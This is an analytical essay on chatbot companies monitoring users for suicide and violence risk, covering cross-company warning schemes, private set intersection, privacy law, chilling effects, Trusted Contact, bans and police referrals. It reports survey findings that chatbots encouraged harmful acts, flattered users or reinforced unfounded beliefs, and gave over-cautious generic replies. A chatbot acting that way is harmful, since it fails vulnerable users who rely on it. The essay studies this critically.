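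GamProtect is probably the closest equivalent to one chatbot company warning another about a user. There is little published evidence on what happened to the customers it excluded, and a count of exclusions would not show whether they gambled less or just moved to unlicensed sites. Exclusion would also work badly for chatbots. A betting company protects a customer by turning them away, but if every chatbot turned Teresa away, she could lose the only one she can talk to at three in the morning.

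### Sharing content and sharing accounts

Social media companies already exchange warnings about suicide and self-harm content through Thrive, a programme that the Mental Health Coalition, an American nonprofit, launched in September 2024. Davis (2024) describes how it works in *Preventing Suicide and Self-Harm Content Spreading Online*. When a member company finds a graphic image of self-harm, or a video promoting a dangerous challenge, it can share a hash, a numerical code that corresponds to the file. Other members can then look for the same or similar material on their own services. The first signals shared did not identify any account or person.

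Thrive began with Meta, Snap and TikTok. The Mental Health Coalition's *2024 Impact Report* (2025) records that Discord, Patreon and Pinterest joined within a few months, but it gives no figures for how many signals the members shared or what they did with them. A chatbot company could use Thrive's hashes to recognise an uploaded picture that is already circulating, but they would not help with Teresa, whose messages are new text about her own life.

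Lantern, a programme against child sexual exploitation, goes further by sharing account details. Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* reports that 31 member companies, three of them financial institutions, shared 983,602 signals that year. Most were web addresses and hashes. Only 6,941, or 0.7%, were account information, such as the names suspects used on another service.

Members reported acting against 31,504 accounts in 2025 because of Lantern signals, although another page of the same report gives 31,485. That was down from 102,082 in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. Companies choose whether to report results and count them in different ways, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that Lantern became less useful. But the Tech Coalition acknowledges that members shared less account information than the year before, and it wants them to send more recent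 leads.

One good lead can reveal several accounts. In one case, signals from Meta helped the payments company Block find 18 Cash App accounts that appeared linked to the sale of abuse material. The published figures don't show how many leads pointed to innocent people, so outsiders can't calculate Lantern's precision.

Lantern's rules offer some protection against mistakes. A company that receives a signal must investigate and find a breach of its own rules before it acts, and the system has no automatic enforcement. When the suspected offender is a child, the member that found the account takes extra care to verify the evidence and shares it only with the company directly affected. Members also agree to challenge governments that try to access the database and to disclose any attempt within 14 days, according to BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights.

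| Scheme | What companies share | Must companies join? | Who starts the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUGAS | A person's deposits and whether they are playing | Yes, if licensed | The system, for every customer |
| GAMSTOP | A person's request to be blocked | Yes, if licensed | The person |
| GamProtect | A warning about a person | No | A company |
| Thrive | Content | No | A company |
| Lantern | Content and accounts | No | A company |

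Lantern identifies suspected offenders, while a chatbot scheme would identify the people it was trying to protect. A chatbot company's warning would also be harder to check. If Discord tells Roblox about an account that it suspects of grooming children, Roblox can look for messages that break its rules. If OpenAI told another company that Teresa seemed desperate, that company might find only edits to a CV. It could not tell whether OpenAI was wrong or Teresa was telling its own chatbot less.

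The Tech Coalition planned to start a group in 2026 for companies that offer AI services. Chatbot companies may therefore become used to sharing signals through Lantern, although it covers only child sexual exploitation.

### Comparing lists without showing them

Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that two chatbot companies could use to find out which users they are both worried about, without revealing who else is on their lists. Each company enters a list of identifiers, such as email addresses, and each learns which ones appear on both lists. In the basic version, they learn only how many other identifiers are on the other company's list.

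If companies exchanged ordinary hashes of the addresses, a company could hash every address it already knew and look for matches. One common form of private set intersection prevents this by having each company scramble the hashes with its own secret number.

Suppose Company A has flagged Teresa, Omar and Li, and Company B has flagged Teresa, Ruth and Jan. They proceed as follows:

1. Both use the same public rule to turn each email address into a number. Teresa's becomes 4.
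2. Each company chooses a secret exponent, 3 for A and 5 for B. It raises its own numbers to that power, divides by 47 and keeps the remainder. At A, 4³ is 64, which leaves 17. At B, 4⁵ is 1,024, which leaves 37.
3. The companies exchange these remainders. Each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power, keeps the remainder after dividing by 47, and returns the results in the same order.
4. Each company looks for numbers that appear on both final lists.

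| Company | Person | Starting number | After the company's own exponent | After both exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Teresa | 4 | 17 | **34** |
| A | Omar | 9 | 24 | 25 |
| A | Li | 6 | 28 | 2 |
| B | Teresa | 4 | 37 | **34** |
| B | Ruth | 3 | 8 | 42 |
| B | Jan | 21 | 36 | 32 |

Teresa ends up as 34 on both lists because the order of the exponents makes no difference: (4³)⁵ = (4⁵)³. Each company knows which of its own entries became 34, so both learn that they have Teresa in common. Company A also sees 42 and 32, but it can't trace them to Ruth and Jan without B's secret exponent. With numbers this small, A could try every possibility, but real systems use numbers so large that this would take far too long.

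The companies still have to decide who goes on the lists. Suppose the million users in the earlier example each split their ten sessions equally between two companies that use the same identifier for each person. If each company listed every user it had flagged at least once, 452 of the 1,000 people at risk and about 9,200 others would appear on both lists. If each listed only users it had flagged at least twice, both lists would include 69 people at risk and about 15 others.

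A central file that added up each person's flags and required a total of four would do better, finding 121 people at risk with about 30 false alarms. It would include someone with three flags at one company and one at the other, whom the second pair of lists would miss. More complex cryptographic methods can add up the counts without showing either company the other's count. But they would have to process identifiers for everyone with at least one flag, and almost none of those people would be at risk.

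### What a match leaves unsolved

Private set intersection finds only exact matches. If Teresa signed up for ChatGPT with her personal email address and for the companion app with a throwaway one, the two addresses would produce unrelated numbers, and the companies would miss the match. Phone numbers would work better, but not every app asks for one. Even prescription databases can miss a match.

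The method also doesn't verify that a flag is correct. A novelist writing about suicide could appear on both companies' lists, because classifiers trained on similar text are likely to make the same mistakes. The companies would then treat the match as strong confirmation, although it added very little evidence. If Company B lowered its threshold for her because of A's warning and then flagged her, A might treat B's flag as new evidence that its original flag was correct.

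A mistaken warning is harder to correct once companies have shared it. Lantern's members removed 44,210 signals in 2025, including 453 pieces of account information, but each company can remove only the signals it uploaded. If OpenAI wrongly reported someone to four other companies, OpenAI would have to withdraw the warning, and all four would have to undo any action they had taken because of it.

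A warning can also outlast the problem. Since July 2026, German gambling sites have been able to offer slot machine stakes of up to €5, but only to customers who have never been on OASIS, the national self-exclusion register. Someone who excluded themselves for a few months and then recovered is still subject to the lower limit. That is a minor restriction, but it would be more troubling if a chatbot remained guarded with someone for years because of a few bad months.

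A match also reveals sensitive health information, even though the companies share no transcripts. When Company B learns that Teresa is on both lists, it learns that she uses Company A's chatbot and that A thinks she may be suicidal. A dishonest company could learn much more by entering its entire customer list, which would reveal every customer whom the other company had flagged. Auditors could check the lists, or the companies could agree on a maximum list size, but the cryptography does not stop anyone from entering false information.

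In the European Union, a company generally needs a special legal ground to process health data. One such ground is explicit consent. Another is protecting someone's life, but it applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and Teresa can usually be asked for consent. British law gives companies somewhat more room by allowing some processing without consent to safeguard people at risk. Companies that replace email addresses with codes are still subject to these rules if the purpose is to recognise a particular person.

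American privacy law is looser, but companies can still face charges there. The online therapy company BetterHelp paid $7.8 million to settle charges brought by the Federal Trade Commission in 2023, which included giving customers' email addresses to Facebook for advertising. BetterHelp had hashed the addresses, but Facebook could match them to its users and so learn that they had sought therapy. A suicide warning would have a much better purpose than an advertisement, but the disclosure would be similar, and users would have reason to object if nobody had asked for their consent.

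### Whether companies should share anyway

Sharing is easiest to justify for people a company has already banned for serious threats of violence. If the Tumbler Ridge shooter had moved to a competitor after OpenAI banned her, the competitor would have had none of her history. A scheme limited to such bans would involve relatively few people and fairly strong evidence, and it could copy Lantern's rule that the recipient must investigate before acting.

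Warning a competitor about her would have been better than not warning it, because a second company would have had its own reviewers and rules and might have reached a different decision. But OpenAI did not call the police about her first account, and the competitor might have done nothing either, so we should not expect too much from such warnings.

Better safeguards within each company would probably help more people at risk of suicide than warnings shared between companies, with much less disclosure. Most people seem to use only one chatbot, and lawsuits suggest that companies have missed plenty of risk within a single account. Supporters of shared warnings can still argue that no company can find warning signs in conversations it doesn't have, and that the minority who use several chatbots may include many of the people who most need help.

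Companies also need people to review the warnings they receive. Pulitzer Center's account of OpenAI's overstretched review team suggests that another company's flags could join a long queue. A company that ignores a warning may later have to explain why in court. BSR raised a similar concern about Lantern, where legal pressure to act on every signal could discourage companies from taking part or lead them to act automatically. Lawmakers could reduce this pressure by protecting companies that assess warnings carefully, even if they decide not to act. Without such protection, every company that received a warning would have the same incentive that leads banks to over-report.

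The most serious objection is that people may stop confiding in any chatbot if they think one company will tell the others. They could also avoid the scheme by running an open model on their own computers, where no company would see the conversation. A compulsory scheme could therefore leave some of the people it was meant to find with less protection, much as strict gambling rules may push some players towards unlicensed sites.

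Companies could avoid much of this by asking the user first, as GAMSTOP does. While she is feeling well, Teresa could link her two chatbots and allow each to warn the other if she seemed to be at serious risk. This would reliably link the accounts and, if the companies explained it clearly, give them her explicit consent. She could also decide what the chatbots should do after a warning. For example, she might want both to ask how she is sleeping, but neither to contact her brother.

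An opt-in scheme would miss people determined to hide their distress, and many others would never get round to joining. A compulsory scheme would also struggle to find many of these people, since they could use a different email address for each service. GAMSTOP shows that large numbers of people will ask companies to act together on their behalf, at least when they recognise the harm in themselves. OpenAI could find out whether chatbot users want this too by asking them in its Trusted Contact feature.

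## What does this monitoring cost the people it watches?

A company that links people's chats has to keep information about everyone, because it can't know in advance who will be in danger. In the earlier example of a million users, the company would be watching 999,000 people who were not at risk. A smaller group would also bear the burden of being flagged. The three-flag rule flagged about 1,180 people, and 860 of them were not at risk.

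### What the company has to keep

To connect Teresa's chats, a company needs her past conversations or notes on them, a judgement about what they imply for her mental health, and a record of which accounts are hers. The company inferred that she might be suicidal from what she wrote about her sleep and her brother. A lawyer in a custody dispute could read a one-line note about suicide risk in seconds, while reading a year of her conversations might take a week.

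Such records conflict with features that people use for privacy. ChatGPT works without an account, and it offers temporary chats, which stay out of its memory and which OpenAI normally deletes within 30 days. A monitor that ignored temporary chats would miss anyone who used them to hide a crisis, but one that included them would break the promise that makes them useful. Deleting an ordinary chat raises the same problem. If Teresa deletes Wednesday's chat about sleep, the company must either delete its note too, which lets her erase a warning sign, or keep information that she thinks is gone.

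Some people want a chatbot to remember them. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. One respondent said ChatGPT often forgot what they had told it, which made them feel worse. The researchers suggest summaries that users can inspect, correct or delete. These would suit someone preparing for a therapy session, but a safety monitor could not rely on notes that a person in crisis could delete.

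### Identity checks for everyone

A company can link accounts more reliably if it knows who its users are. But it can't limit identity checks to the people it wants to find, because it doesn't know which accounts are theirs. Suppose 1,000 of its million users are at risk, and 200 of those have a second account. To find all 200 through identity checks, the company would have to check all million users, or 5,000 for each at-risk person with a second account. If the checks were optional, people with something to hide would skip them.

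Age rules already push companies toward this kind of monitoring. OpenAI uses behaviour and other signals to estimate whether a user is under 18. Constantin reports that the company now keeps checking new signals and moves people to the teen version when it sees fit. If the automated system misjudges an adult, that person may have to prove their age to an outside company, Persona.

Those proofs of identity can also be stolen. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that attackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a contractor that handled age appeals. From 2007, South Korea required big websites to verify the identity of people who posted on them, and in 2011 hackers took the details of about 35 million users of two popular sites. The country's Constitutional Court struck down the rule a year later, partly because there was little evidence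 that it had reduced illegal posts.

### Whether people say less

Researchers do not seem to have tested experimentally whether telling chatbot users that a company will combine their chats to look for suicide risk changes what they disclose. In the closest study, *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025), 127 Americans talked to a chatbot for a few minutes on each of two days. The chatbot introduced itself to about half of them as a friendly stranger that would forget them, and to the rest as a companion that would remember them. It asked about loneliness on one day and hobbies on the other, in random order.

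When people discussed loneliness before hobbies, those who talked to the chatbot without memory rated their comfort at about 5.9 out of 7, against 5.2 for those whose chatbot had memory. When hobbies came first, the difference in comfort disappeared, and people enjoyed the later conversation about loneliness more with the chatbot that had memory. Ratings of honesty did not differ significantly in either order, so there is no good evidence that memory made people less truthful.

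Risk monitoring could have a larger effect, because none of these participants had reason to fear that someone would call a relative or the police. Cox and colleagues logged every conversation for technical reasons, including those with the chatbot that promised to forget, but did not read them. What participants were told about storage affected their comfort, even though all the conversations were stored.

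*It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020) analyzed short written explanations from 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent cited unwanted practical consequences, chiefly being put in hospital against their will, which some expected even for mild thoughts. Shame mattered less. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the therapist reduced or controlled the threat of hospital.

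Those clients had all concealed something, so the study can't show how common concealment is. *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians* (Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 6,770 adults in 12 countries who had at some time thought about suicide. The share who had ever hidden these thoughts from a clinician ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States. Painful feelings were the most common kind of reason, at up to 35.6%, so fear of the consequences explains only part of the concealment.

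Young people give similar answers. *Non-disclosing youth* is a survey of 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional. According to Life in Mind's summary, 39% had never told the professional about these thoughts. In the published results, 133 respondents gave doubts about confidentiality as a reason. One student quoted in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* was studying away from home and hesitated to be honest with a new counsellor because they did not know the local reporting laws.

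People may turn to chatbots partly to escape these risks. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21.3% had used AI because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody to watch him during a hospital stay. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a phone interview less than 24 hours later. Suicidal thoughts can pass within a day, so some of the denials may have been true, but the figure suggests that people tell software things they won't tell a person. They might stop if they knew the software would pass those things on to a person.

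The best-known measurement of a chilling effect, in which fear of being watched discourages lawful behaviour, is a 2016 study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney. He compared views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after Edward Snowden's June 2013 revelations about American surveillance. Views fell by 20% and stayed lower, according to the Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*. Other news may have contributed to the fall, though, and reading about terrorism is very different from confiding in a chatbot.

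People also appear to confide in chatbots despite their worries. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, of whom 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Nearly half had still discussed their health. But these users may not know how exposed they are. Only 25% of people in a June 2026 survey by DuckDuckGo, which sells privacy products, knew that the government can subpoena AI chats, according to *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots* (2026). People who talk freely now may stop once a court case or a mistaken referral makes the news.

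A rough calculation shows how much silence would cancel the benefit. Suppose a company's present checks find 30% of people at risk, and joining their chats would raise that to 40%. If a share *d* of people at risk stop disclosing anything, the company finds 40% × (1 − *d*). It does better than before only if

*d* < 1 − (old recall ÷ new recall)

which here is 25%. If joining the chats raised recall only from 30% to 33%, the limit would be about 9%. The calculation also leaves out what the silent people lose, since many of them were getting some comfort from the chatbot.

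### How records gain new uses

An early American court case about this kind of record involved prescription monitoring. In 1972 New York passed a law requiring the state to collect the names and addresses of everyone who received certain dangerous but legal drugs. Patients and doctors sued, and in *Whalen v. Roe* (1977) the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. The state kept the records under lock, limited access to a few dozen officials and destroyed them after five years. The justices accepted that privacy fears had discouraged some use of the drugs, but noted that pharmacies were still filling about 100,000 prescriptions for them a month.

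Oregon later required police to get a court order based on probable cause before they could see a patient's records in its own database. The federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) demanded records with administrative subpoenas, which its officials issue without a judge's approval, and Oregon sued. The American Civil Liberties Union joined the case on behalf of several patients and a doctor. In 2014 a federal judge ruled that the DEA's practice violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2017, holding that federal law overrode Oregon's court-order requirement. It also held that the patients and doctor had no standing to seek relief of their own, so it did not settle the constitutional question.

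Oregon built the database for doctors and protected it by law, but federal agents could still get the records without going to a judge. A chatbot company's promise to use its notes only for safety is weaker protection than a state law.

Bank reporting met the same objections. The Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act in 1974, and two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, it held that customers had no constitutional privacy interest in records kept by their bank. Congress restored some protection in 1978. But in 2001, after the September 11 attacks, it added intelligence work against terrorism to the Bank Secrecy Act's stated purposes, which had been criminal, tax and regulatory investigations. In 2018 the Supreme Court declined to apply *Miller* to records of where someone's phone had been. Chat logs arguably reveal even more, so people may have a reasonable case for similar protection.

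Governments are asking for chatbot data more often. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 requests for the content of users' conversations or other material, and disclosed data in response to 62 of them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 such requests in the first half of 2026. Requests for other account data rose from 224 to 620, and emergency requests from 10 to 28. These numbers are small beside ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI doesn't separate out requests that involved safety notes or flags. But the longer it keeps such notes, the more material governments will be able to request.

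### What the law requires

The EU's strict rules on health data also cover inferences. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a customer's online order for a medicine sold only in pharmacies counts as health data, even if it is only probable that the medicine is for the customer. By that reasoning, a note that Teresa may be suicidal is health data too, even if it is wrong. She could ask the company for a copy of the note, ask for it to be corrected, and object to a purely automated decision with serious effects on her. A company would therefore find it hard to keep such notes secret from European users.

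The EU has no specific rule on how a companion chatbot must respond to a suicidal user. Its AI Act bans systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities and cause significant harm. From August 2026, the Act also requires chatbots to make clear that they are not human. Data protection authorities can also act, as Italy's did in 2025 when it fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million for processing personal data without a proper legal basis and failing to check users' ages.

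Two American states have addressed suicidal users directly. New York's law took effect in November 2025, and California's in January 2026.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm that a user expresses, and refer the user to crisis services | Maintain a protocol against producing suicidal content, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services |
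| Reporting | None to the state | From July 2027, yearly figures on referrals to crisis services, without personal information |
| Enforcement | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Lawsuits by injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation |

Both laws depend on what the user expresses. Teresa never mentions suicide, so her companion app could comply with either law without detecting her. Neither law requires a company to compare sessions. However, New York defines a companion partly by its use of remembered information to personalise the relationship, so the companies its law covers already store some of the information a safety monitor would need. California's yearly figures will count referrals but won't include what people did after receiving them.

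Both states protect inferences less than Europe does. Californians can ask a company what it has inferred about them, according to a 2022 opinion by the state's attorney general. But their right to deletion covers information the company collected from them, which may not include its inferences. New York's governor vetoed a broad health privacy bill in December 2025. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, mainly covers healthcare providers and insurers, so it usually doesn't apply to a general-purpose chatbot.

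The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) counted around 100 chatbot bills across the United States in 2026, of which 16 became law. A company that operates nationally may find it simplest to apply the strictest rule everywhere, including to users in states that require nothing.

### A more careful answer, or a helpline

How much a flag harms a user depends on how the company responds. Responses differ in who finds out about the flag and how easily the user can undo them.

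| Response | Who finds out | What the user can do if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A more careful answer | Possibly nobody, including the user | Explain, or start again elsewhere |
| Crisis resources | The user | Ignore them |
| Human review | The company's reviewers | Nothing, if they don't know about it |
| Trusted Contact | A friend or relative | Explain to that person |
| A ban | The user, and sometimes a parent | Appeal |
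| A police referral | The police, and often family and neighbours | Explain to officers, or go to court |

The people most at risk report the worst treatment from chatbots, which is a good reason to make chatbots' answers more careful. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants whether a chatbot had ever encouraged something harmful, discouraged them from talking to other people or reinforced an unfounded belief. At least one of these was reported by 44% of people with no active suicidal thoughts in the past year, 67% of those who had them, and 19 of the 21 who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital. People who used AI more often were no more likely to report such behaviour, so heavier use probably doesn't explain the difference. But the participants relied on memory, and distress may affect how people interpret a reply.

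Too much caution is also harmful. In the same survey, 81% of people had received generic or repetitive replies, which were associated with worse outcomes almost as strongly as flattery was. A falsely flagged user who asks a blunt question and gets only platitudes may feel rejected without knowing why. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI is working to apply its stricter limits on misusable information to anyone it predicts is under 18, even if their chats show no sign of violence. An adult chemistry student whom it mistakes for a minor would then get less help without being flagged.

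Showing helplines places little burden on users, but there is little evidence that it changes what they do. About 89% of survey participants had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support. Those who saw such suggestions more often were not significantly more likely to contact a professional, with an odds ratio of 1.09, where 1 means no association (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with doubled odds of contacting someone the participant trusted. The survey can't establish cause, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a worthwhile benefit from helplines. Still, the results suggest that a company should not assume users have received help because it showed them a helpline banner.

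### Human review and Trusted Contact

Human reviewers can prevent a false alarm from going further, but only by reading private conversations. Every fortnight, they would read the chats of about 860 people who were in no danger if the monitor used the three-flag rule, or about 16,000 if it used the two-flag rule. Because the signs are spread out, they would have to read several of each person's conversations. A monitor that joins chats therefore exposes more of a user's life to reviewers than one that judges each chat separately. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality, which lowers the chance of a leak, but many users would still mind a stranger reading what they wrote.

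Trusted Contact goes further by notifying someone the user knows. The user can choose only one adult, who has to accept within a week. Before any message goes out, ChatGPT encourages the user to contact that person and suggests ways to start the conversation. Users can change or remove their contact at any time, and contacts can withdraw too.

The feature could reach people whose families know very little about their distress. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told a chatbot, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and thought her job search was the cause. A short message might have led them to ask whether something else was wrong.

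Nobody has published results on whether Trusted Contact works. The best indirect evidence comes from an American trial with 448 teenagers hospitalized for suicide risk. Half of them named adults they trusted, and the researchers trained these adults and phoned them regularly for three months. The researchers checked death records 11 to 14 years later and found that two people in that group had died of any cause, compared with 13 in the other group. The difference is large, but it is based on only 15 deaths, and the adults had far more support than a one-line notification offers.

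Few people may have set up the feature by the time they need it. It has to be set up before a crisis, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that this may be difficult for someone already in one. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 40% of participants had turned to AI partly because they had no one they trusted to talk to.

A false alarm here tells the contact something the user can't take back. 62% of participants said they confided in AI because they did not want to burden or worry another person, the most common reason given. Teresa thinks her brother would be better off without her. A mistaken message to him might confirm her belief that she is a nuisance, although a correct one might lead to a conversation that shows her she is wrong. The choice of contact can also go out of date, for example if the user has become afraid of a partner they used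 to trust.

People most at risk of suicide are the least keen on being offered resources or handed over to a human. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves. Three replies continued the conversation, and three offered resources or a handover. The researchers took the average rank of the conversational replies and subtracted the average rank of the others. Scores could range from −3 to +3, with positive scores favouring resources and handovers. People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year scored +1.30, people who had had such thoughts scored +0.54, and people with at least two markers of risk scored +0.07.

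Even the last group was evenly split, so a company that always escalates, or never does, would go against the wishes of about half the people it most wants to help. Asking people beforehand, as Trusted Contact does, is a sensible way to handle this.

### Losing sight of someone after a ban

Research on bans mostly concerns online communities. After Reddit closed two hateful forums in 2015, researchers at Georgia Tech found that many members left the site and that those who stayed cut their hateful language by at least 80%. When Reddit later acted against two other communities, members moved to websites of their own. Both groups posted less, but the remaining members of one became more hostile. A ban can therefore improve the service that imposes it while leaving a smaller, more hostile group elsewhere.

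For one person in danger, where a banned user goes next matters more than the average effect of bans. Suppose a company bans 100 people over violent messages, 40 of them open new accounts, and the company recognises 25. Before the ban, it could read what all 100 were writing. Afterwards, it can knowingly follow only those 25. Another 15 are using its service unrecognised, and it has no information on the remaining 60. Some of those 60 will have calmed down, while others may be making the same plans with another chatbot, and the company can't tell which. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's case was roughly like that of the 15 who returned unrecognised.

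A ban can also remove someone's only support. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 16.3% of participants used no support other than AI, and 70% of that group had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Some patients did badly when their doctors abruptly stopped their opioids, which is a reason to expect that some people would do badly if a company cut off their access to AI.

OpenAI plans to pause accounts after it has ended several violent chats. A pause does less damage than a permanent ban, because the person may come back to the same account with the same history. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and Constantin reports that the company is working on alerts for pauses too. For an adult who lives alone, no one is alerted unless a reviewer decides to tell someone.

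Companies still have reasons to ban people. A chatbot that keeps answering someone who is planning an attack may help with the plan, and a company that knowingly let this continue would be in a terrible position if the attack took place. The company could instead keep the account open, restrict it heavily and have a person monitor it. It could then still see what the user was doing, but this would be expensive and would turn a consumer product into a means of surveillance for as long as the user stayed.

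### When a company calls the police

OpenAI refers a case to the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. According to O'Leary, its loosened criteria do not require a user to have discussed a target, a method or a time. The change probably also leads OpenAI to refer more people who would never have hurt anyone, because a referral now requires less evidence.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no count of resulting arrests or charges and no figure for any earlier quarter. To support its statement that referrals were disrupting violent plots, the company linked to two news stories, one of them about a farmer in Brazil.

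InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a BBC report, describes the arrest of a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who had written to ChatGPT for almost two months about wanting to kill people, including his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. State police arrested him on 19 June, three days after the case reached them, because they believed he meant to act by the 20th. They also believed he planned to kill himself. A police official said officers had confirmed everything the company reported.

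The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him without charge, though the investigation was still continuing in September. He has to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son. His lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot and committed no crime. According to Rijo, the lawyer also argues that OpenAI passed on only the man's side of the conversation, which would make it hard to judge how the chatbot's replies influenced him.

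The known facts don't show whether this referral saved a child or put a disturbed man in jail for his fantasies. Many referrals will be equally unclear, because when police interrupt a plot early, there is little evidence of what would have happened. OpenAI could at least publish how often police found something that supported the warning and how often they found nothing.

There are good reasons for OpenAI's policy of not referring people to the police when they are a danger only to themselves. The usual response would be a welfare check, in which officers visit someone to see whether they are safe. Some of these visits save the life of a person who has harmed themselves or is about to, but in others officers injure or kill the person they came to check on. In 2022 The Washington Post reported that over about three years American police had shot dead 178 people whom callers had asked them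 to help. In Canada, an officer killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, during a welfare check in 2020. There is no national count of welfare checks in the United States, so nobody can work out how often they cause or prevent harm.

The largest precedent is Facebook, which began using software to look for suicidal posts in 2017. A year later, it said that it had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people. It did not report how many of them had been in danger or how they fared afterwards.

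A visit can also lead to a stay in hospital against the person's will. In 2025 the economists Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy studied such cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where people were assigned to doctors almost at random. Among people whom some doctors would have kept in hospital and others would have released, a forced stay more than doubled the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months. The finding does not apply to people whom every doctor would have admitted. But a monitor that lowers its threshold to catch faint signs will mostly add borderline cases, so the finding is directly relevant to people like Teresa.

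So many people discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT that police visits could not be a general response. NPR estimates that more than a million people do so each week. If OpenAI referred only 1% of them, police would have to make about 10,000 visits a week. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made roughly 15 referrals a week over violence. The American crisis line 988 sends emergency services in fewer than 2% of calls. Its counsellors can first talk to the caller and agree on a plan, which a company reading old chats cannot do.

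### Whether the protections work

One answer to these concerns from companies and others who favour monitoring is to delete the records soon. A company that writes 1,000 notes a day would hold 30,000 if it kept each one for a month and 365,000 if it kept each one for a year. A month would have been long enough to cover Teresa's three chats, which fell within two weeks, but not someone's slow decline over a winter.

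Keeping data only briefly reduces what a thief or an investigator can get, but a court can suspend deletion. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including temporary chats and those deleted by users who had no part in the lawsuit. The order lasted until September. Early deletion also doesn't protect anyone whose relative or local police already know about their chats.

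A promise to use the notes only for safety protects people better from the company than from the state. American regulators can punish a company that breaks its word, as BetterHelp's settlement showed, and European law limits new uses of data already collected. But neither safeguard would necessarily stop a valid subpoena. Encrypting the notes so that the company couldn't read them would protect people more, but it would also prevent reviewers from reading them.

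Getting users' consent answers the objection that nobody asked them about the monitoring. This works well for Trusted Contact, where the user picks the person and understands roughly what will happen. It works less well for notes and linked accounts if the only notice is a paragraph in the terms of service. A plain explanation might also lead users to hide less. The therapy clients who hid their thoughts often had exaggerated ideas of what would put them in hospital, and participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues ranked openness about privacy limits second among seven qualities they wanted from a chatbot. A company could tell users which kinds of conversation a person might read and which might lead to a call. Some users would use this information to avoid detection, but many already keep quiet because they imagine consequences worse than the real ones.

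Human review before anyone outside learns of a flag is probably the most effective of these protections against false alarms. If reviewers correctly judged 90% of the people flagged by the three-flag rule, they would pass on about 290 who were at risk and 86 who were not, raising precision from 27% to 77%. At 70% accuracy, precision would be 47%, and reviewers would wrongly dismiss almost 100 people at risk. Accuracy may be closer to 70% for faint signs, given how little clinicians agreed when they rated short exchanges in the SIM-VAIL audit. Review also doesn't help people who object to a stranger reading their chats.
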